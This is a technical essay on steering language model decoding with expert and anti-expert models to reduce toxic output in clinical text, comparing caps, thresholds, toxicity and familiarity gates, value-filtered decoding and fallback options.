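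A misleading table can be worse than no table. When An and colleagues asked for elementary text but used the scores for another reading level, accuracy fell from 91.7 to 9.5 per cent. Shuffling the scores at random reduced accuracy less. A table built from comments could mislead in the same way if words that signal abuse in comments are neutral or polite in the clinic.

### What each remedy requires

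Of these remedies, only ULD is designed to stop correcting on unfamiliar text. The compute listed below is in addition to what the base model needs to run.

| Remedy | Data needed | Running cost | Remaining mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained pair | Wanted and unwanted text from every domain | Two reference models, which can be small | Text from domains or periods not yet added |
| Goodtriever | The same, but with no training | Two searches per token and memory for the datastores | Distant examples can steer as strongly as close ones |
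| ULD | Unwanted text with paraphrases, and varied text on which to be flat | About a quarter of the base model's computing | The assistant may not be flat on new text, and new harms get no correction |
| Several anti-experts | Unwanted text or a weak model for each | One more model for each anti-expert | Shared errors survive, and specialist knowledge is diluted |
| Prompts | None for training | Two more passes of the base model | The base model may misjudge what is unwanted |
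| Word statistics | Labelled text of each class | Almost none | Scores ignore context, and unknown words can get a boost |

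## Limiting the correction where the reference models are unreliable

A deployer who keeps the existing reference models can still adjust when and how strongly the offset acts. Most rules for this rely on a signal, such as the base model's confidence or a classifier's score, and fail when that signal is wrong.

The table applies several rules to the earlier three-token example, where steering at α = 2 nearly removed the harmful token on familiar text but reversed the order of the harmless tokens A and B on unfamiliar text.

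| Rule | A / B / harmful, unfamiliar text | Harmful, familiar text |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 60 / 30 / 10% | 10% |
| α = 2 everywhere | 10.3 / 82.8 / 6.9% | 0.7% |
| α = 0.5 everywhere | 44.7 / 44.7 / 10.5% | 5.3% |
| Multiplier between 1/1.5 and 1.5 | 42.1 / 47.4 / 10.5% | 6.9% |
| Multiplier no higher than 1 | 27.3 / 54.5 / 18.2% | 0.7% |
| Ban the most penalised token | 0 / 75 / 25% | 0% |
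| α = 0.5 on unfamiliar text only | 44.7 / 44.7 / 10.5% | 0.7% |

### A lower α

Lowering α everywhere requires no signal, but it weakens good corrections along with bad ones. It also doesn't help with the harm on the unfamiliar text. At any α between 0 and 1, the harmful token's probability is slightly above its original 10 per cent, because A loses more weight than B gains.

The best argument for a lower α is the dialect gap that Xu and colleagues measured, which grew with steering strength. But a small reduction may not restore much quality. In *GTA*, Kim and Cho (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to write restaurant reviews, emotional tweets and news, then steered it with the published DExperts reference models. All of this text differs considerably from the comments in the reference corpus. Halving α from 1.0 to 0.5 raised the share of toxic outputs from 0.05 to 0.48 per cent, yet the grammar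 score rose only from 41.5 to 42.9, while the unsteered model scored 84.6. The damage is far greater than in Liu and colleagues' tests, which used a higher α, so some of it may come from Kim and Cho's implementation.

For activation steering, *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives a "sweet spot", a range of strengths strong enough to favour the wanted tokens but too weak to collapse the distribution onto a few of them. An offset that tracks the wrong feature may have no such range, so it makes sense to choose α separately for each kind of text.

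*Distribution-Aligned Decoding for Efficient LLM Task Adaptation* (2025) estimates a strength from labelled examples. With the offset in place of that method's own steering vector, the estimate for one position, where $y$ is the correct next token, is approximately

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\Delta(y) - \sum_v P(v)\,\Delta(v)}{\sum_v \Delta(v)^2}$$

Averaging over many positions gives one constant for the task, which is positive if correct tokens tend to have above-average offsets. Suppose that in the three-token example A is correct twice as often as B, and the harmful token is never correct. The average is then 0.07 on the familiar text and −0.02 on the unfamiliar text. The 0.07 should not be used as the steering strength, because the formula gives only a small first step towards the best value. But an average near or below zero suggests turning steering off for that group of texts.

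### A cap on the offset

A cap limits how much steering can change any one token's weight. With a limit $M$, the multiplier becomes

$$m(v) = \min\!\left(M,\ \max\!\left(\tfrac{1}{M},\ \Big(\tfrac{P^+(v)}{P^-(v)}\Big)^{\alpha}\right)\right)$$

The cap ensures that the odds between two tokens never change by more than a factor of $M^2$, or 2.25 when $M$ is 1.5. It depends only on the size of the correction, which doesn't show whether the correction is right. In the example, the largest correction is the justified one, a factor of 1/16 on the harmful token in familiar text, and the cap removes most of it.

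Capping only the increases keeps that penalty, but on unfamiliar text it raises the harmful token's probability to 18.2 per cent. This happens because steering still cuts A's weight to a quarter, while the cap stops B's weight from rising enough to make up the difference.

A cap also doesn't stop small errors in the same direction from compounding. In the earlier dialect example, each multiplier was about 1.2, which is below the cap, so the 55-fold shift remains.

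Developers should calculate the cap from probabilities, as in the formula, and not from raw logits. Adding a constant to all of one model's logits doesn't affect ordinary steering, but it changes which tokens reach a cap calculated from raw logits.

Merchant and Levy also tried limiting the number of tokens that steering affects. Their rank-based rule bans the $k$ tokens on which the two small models diverge most in the unwanted direction, and keeps the relative odds of the other tokens unchanged. This works well if the ranking is right. In the example, banning one token removes the harmful token on familiar text, but removes A, the best choice, on unfamiliar text.

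### A plausibility threshold

Contrastive decoding's threshold relies on the base model's confidence, so errors in the reference models cannot affect it. Li and colleagues keep a token only if

$$P(v) \ge 0.1 \times \max_u P(u)$$

At this setting, the offset has no effect once the most probable token has more than about 91 per cent of the probability. In the three-token example, the cut-off is 6 per cent, which removes none of the tokens and leaves the result unchanged.

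Li and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.1 worked well for news, Wikipedia text and stories. Their experiments tested general writing quality, so they don't show that 0.1 is a good threshold for a toxicity offset. A clinic could raise the threshold on unfamiliar text so that the offset has fewer choices to affect. But the output would also become less varied and lose rare but correct words more often.

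### Letting α vary by token

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, adjust the strength at every token. They measure the difference δ between the predictions of a base model and a small model trained on toxic text, then set

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\ln(1+\delta)}{1+\ln(1+\delta)}$$

A δ of 1 gives a strength of 0.41, and a δ of 10 gives 0.71. The same number determines how many tokens the method penalises, within fixed limits. The method penalises only tokens that the toxic model favours more than the base model does.

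The rule steers harder when the two models differ more, on the reasoning that a large difference usually signals toxicity. On a clinical note, though, the models may differ simply because the toxic model has learned little about clinical notes, and the rule would then steer hardest where the correction is least reliable.

Shao and colleagues used the method to rewrite toxic training text, then fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the result. Adding the adaptive penalty to a rewriting prompt cut the fine-tuned model's toxicity probability from 0.48 to 0.26 on subjects in the toxic model's training text. On disability, which that text left out, the probability fell less than half as much, from 0.38 to 0.29. All of this text was hate speech, so the experiment does not test the method on a new kind of document.

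Some activation methods have the same weakness. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes Dynamic Activation Composition as comparing the next-token predictions with and without a trial intervention. The method steers weakly if the predictions barely differ and strongly if they differ a lot, whether or not the intervention improves them.

Another possibility is to train a small network to predict the best α for each token. *Test-Time Steering for Lossless Text Compression via Weighted Product of Experts* (2025) did this for text compression. A single α reduced the size of compressed code from 65.7 to 53.9 per cent of the original, and a separate α for each token reduced it to 51.4, so most of the gain came from the single α. In compression, the network has an exact target because the next token is known during training, but a clinic would have to supply the target by labelling acceptable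 and unacceptable notes.

A simpler schedule reduces α with position, for example from $\alpha_0$ to $\alpha_0 e^{-t/\tau}$ after $t$ tokens. This limits how far errors build up but also removes protection late in a document. AlignBeam's short period of mixing had the same drawback on disguised requests.

### Gating by toxicity

Kim and Cho's main proposal, Gated Toxicity Avoidance, applies steering only when a separate classifier detects a risk. The base model proposes a token, and the classifier estimates the probability that the text including that token is toxic. If the estimate exceeds a threshold θ, DExperts chooses the token instead. Otherwise the base model's choice stands. In effect,

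$$\alpha_t = \begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if the toxicity estimate exceeds } \theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They generated 1,000 texts on each of 13 topics, with θ = 0.005. The table gives averages over the topics.

| System | Toxic outputs | On topic | Grammar score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, unsteered | 1.85% | 71.7% | 84.6 | 7.9 |
| DExperts | 0.05% | 62.9% | 41.5 | 43.9 |
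| DExperts with gate | 0.05% | 71.0% | 84.3 | 7.9 |

The gate removed nearly all the damage without letting more toxic text through. It also cut the time to generate 100 texts from 960 seconds to 210, because the large reference models ran less often. Kim and Cho had human readers check gated versions of GeDi and another method, but not gated DExperts.

These results suggest that most of the harm from steering comes from correcting text that needed no correction. In the clearest case, news, only 0.12 per cent of the unsteered texts were toxic, yet ungated DExperts cut the grammar score from 78.6 to 46.3.

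The gate opens at an estimated toxicity of only 0.005. In tests with GeDi, raising this threshold, θ, to 0.5 increased toxic outputs from 0.03 to 0.36 per cent. If the classifier rates African American English (AAE) as even slightly toxic, its score could exceed the lower threshold at almost every word, and the patient would then get ordinary DExperts. A politely worded stereotype, by contrast, may never open the gate. Kim and Cho leave dialect to future work.

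More recent work has applied gating to other kinds of steering. *GAPS* (2026), for example, adds gates to activation steering and tests them on toxicity with Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models.

### Gating by familiarity

A toxicity gate does not check whether the text resembles the reference corpus, so if it opens on a clinical note, the unreliable offset acts at full strength. A familiarity gate would compare the text with the reference corpus and lower α when the two differ too much. The last row of the first table assumes that such a gate works perfectly.

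If it mistakes unfamiliar text for familiar text, B again gets 82.8 per cent. The opposite mistake leaves the harmful token at 5.3 per cent on familiar text instead of lowering it to 0.7 per cent. Such mistakes are likely because every measure that Ren, Luo and colleagues tried failed to detect unfamiliar legal documents.

How closely text resembles the reference models' training data usually varies little within a document, so the clinic could set α once from the prompt and check again as the draft grows. Judging each token separately would risk switching steering on and off mid-sentence.

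### Value-filtered decoding

Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, replace the reference models with a prediction of where the response is heading. Let $V_t$ be the probability that the finished response will be safe if the base model continues from the text so far. The method samples only tokens for which $V_t$ is at least a threshold $c$:

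$$\tilde P(v) \propto \begin{cases}P(v) & \text{if } V_t \ge c \text{ after adding } v\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Tokens that pass the filter keep their relative odds. In the three-token example, a correct filter would remove the harmful token and leave A at 66.7 per cent and B at 33.3 per cent on both kinds of text. If it wrongly rejected A instead, it would leave B at 75 per cent and the harmful token at 25 per cent.

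With exact values of $V_t$, Einbinder and colleagues prove that filtering never makes responses less safe on average. They also bound how often it changes a response that would have been safe anyway. If every prompt has the same probability $p$ of a safe response, the bound is

$$\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

For $p$ = 0.9 and $c$ = 0.5, the filter changes at most 11 per cent of safe responses.

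$V_t$ is unknown in practice, so Einbinder and colleagues estimate it with a small network that reads the base model's internal activations, trained on 5,000 prompts with 16 or 24 responses each. To set $c$, they take a separate set of safe responses, record the lowest estimate in each, and choose $c$ so that only a permitted share of these minima fall below it. This limits unnecessary changes even if the estimates are poor.

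The guarantee requires the calibration responses and new safe responses to be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source. A threshold calibrated on chat therefore isn't guaranteed to meet the limit on clinical notes. The limit is also an average across all safe responses, so if 5 per cent of them are in AAE, a system could change every one of those and still meet a limit of 5 per cent. The guarantee covers only unnecessary changes and doesn't limit how many unsafe responses get through.

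The experiments show how much unnecessary change the safety gains required. HH-RLHF and BeaverTails are collections of prompts for studying helpful and harmful answers.

| Permitted rate of unnecessary changes | Safe responses, HH-RLHF | Safe responses, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 84% | 86% |
| 5% | 83% | 86.5% |
| 25% | 89.5% | 85.5% |
| 45% | 93.5% | 90% |
| 65% | 96% | 92.5% |

A limit of 5 per cent gave no measurable improvement. The larger gains came at settings that allowed the filter to change about half of all safe responses, though a changed response can still be good. At a given level of safety, the filter generally kept responses closer to the base model's than three other methods did, none of which used an expert and anti-expert pair.

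Llama 3.1 8B labelled the training responses and also judged the results, so any systematic error it makes would affect both the training data and the evaluation. The researchers agreed with its labels on 256 of 280 examples. The paper includes examples in which the filter turned a safe answer into an unsafe one, including an answer about petrol bombs.

Einbinder and colleagues tested robustness by adding random noise to the estimates. In 14 of 15 comparisons, the filter was still safer than controlled decoding, which multiplies token probabilities by an exponential of $V_t$. But errors on unfamiliar text may be consistent instead of random. If a network underestimates the safety of every sentence containing "breast", the filter will keep rejecting the word, and drawing more candidates will not help.

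### Weighting several domain experts

A clinic with one pair of reference models for patient messages and another for clinical notes has to decide which to use. Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *DEMIX Layers*, offer a way to estimate the weights. They trained language models with a separate component for each of eight domains, including medical papers, court opinions and Reddit comments. For new text, Bayes' rule gives each domain's weight:

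$$w_j = \frac{P(x_{<t}\mid j)\,P(j)}{\sum_i P(x_{<t}\mid i)\,P(i)}$$

The component that best predicts the text so far gets the most weight. The prior $P(j)$ can be equal for all domains, follow a moving average of earlier weights, or be estimated from a sample of the new domain. Gururangan and colleagues used 100 sequences of about 1,000 tokens for that sample.

The tests covered eight new domains, including COVID-19 papers, contracts and tweets. For the smallest models, the sampled prior gave an average perplexity of 21.4, compared with 27.2 for a plain average of the components and 25.9 for an ordinary model. For the largest, it gave 17.0, almost the same as the 17.1 for an ordinary model trained on equal amounts of each domain.

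DEMix was not designed for anti-experts, and a pair that predicts a text better does not necessarily give a better correction. A developer could adapt it by combining the pairs' offsets as $\sum_j w_j\,\Delta_j(v)$, where each weight should depend on how well both models in the pair predict the text. If the weights depended on the expert alone, a pair could get a low weight on abusive text from its own domain. *On Giant's Shoulders* (2024) is closer to steering, since it adjusts the weight given to each of several small specialist models that guide a larger one. With several tasks, it closed 86.3 per cent of the gap between the untuned large model and full fine-tuning.

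Bayes' rule makes the weights add up to 1 even when no domain fits. If two pairs give a note log-likelihoods of −400 and −405, the better pair gets more than 99 per cent of the weight, although both may predict the note badly. One untested remedy is to add the untuned parent model as another domain with an offset of zero. If the parent gave the note a log-likelihood of −390, it would get nearly all the weight and steering would almost stop.

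### What to do when the correction is switched off

Switching steering off restores the base model's faults, so whether it is better depends on the error rates with and without steering on the flagged text. Suppose the unsteered model uses belittling wording in 2 per cent of flagged notes, and steering halves this rate but introduces a clinical error in 3 per cent. Switching steering off is then clearly better. The choice could reverse if the unsteered model used such wording in 20 per cent of flagged notes and steering rarely introduced a clinical error.

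Many systems return an output even when every option is bad. The output filter that Welbl and colleagues tested draws samples until one has a toxicity score below 0.01. If none does, it returns the sample with the lowest score. Value-filtered decoding returns the candidate with the highest estimated safety when all 40 candidates fail. A clinic should set a minimum standard and have the system send nothing automatically when no output meets it.

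Refusing prevents a harmful reply but can leave an urgent question unanswered. It can also make access to care unequal if the gate is biased. If the gate flags 2 per cent of messages in standard English and 20 per cent in AAE, patients who write in AAE will get refusals ten times as often.

Sending the case to a person avoids relying on either model, but takes staff time. If a clinic produces 10,000 notes a month and the gate flags 5 per cent, reviewing those 500 notes at three minutes each takes 25 hours a month. The reviewer also needs access to the patient's record.

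*CuratorKIT* (2026), a tool for filtering training data, saves effort by escalating only uncertain cases. It accepts text with a toxicity score below 0.1, rejects text above 0.5 and can send the rest to a language model for a second opinion. Its documentation recommends raising the lower limit to 0.2 for clinical and legal text, which often mentions sensitive subjects without being toxic. A clinic could use the same design with a person in place of the language model, but it would need to use its own text to set the limits.

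No published work appears to compare these fallbacks for expert and anti-expert steering. For notes that a clinician already reads and signs, an unsteered draft with a visible warning is a reasonable choice. Replies to patients may go out without such a review, so staff should handle the flagged ones. If no staff are available, the system should decline to answer and tell the patient how to reach someone.
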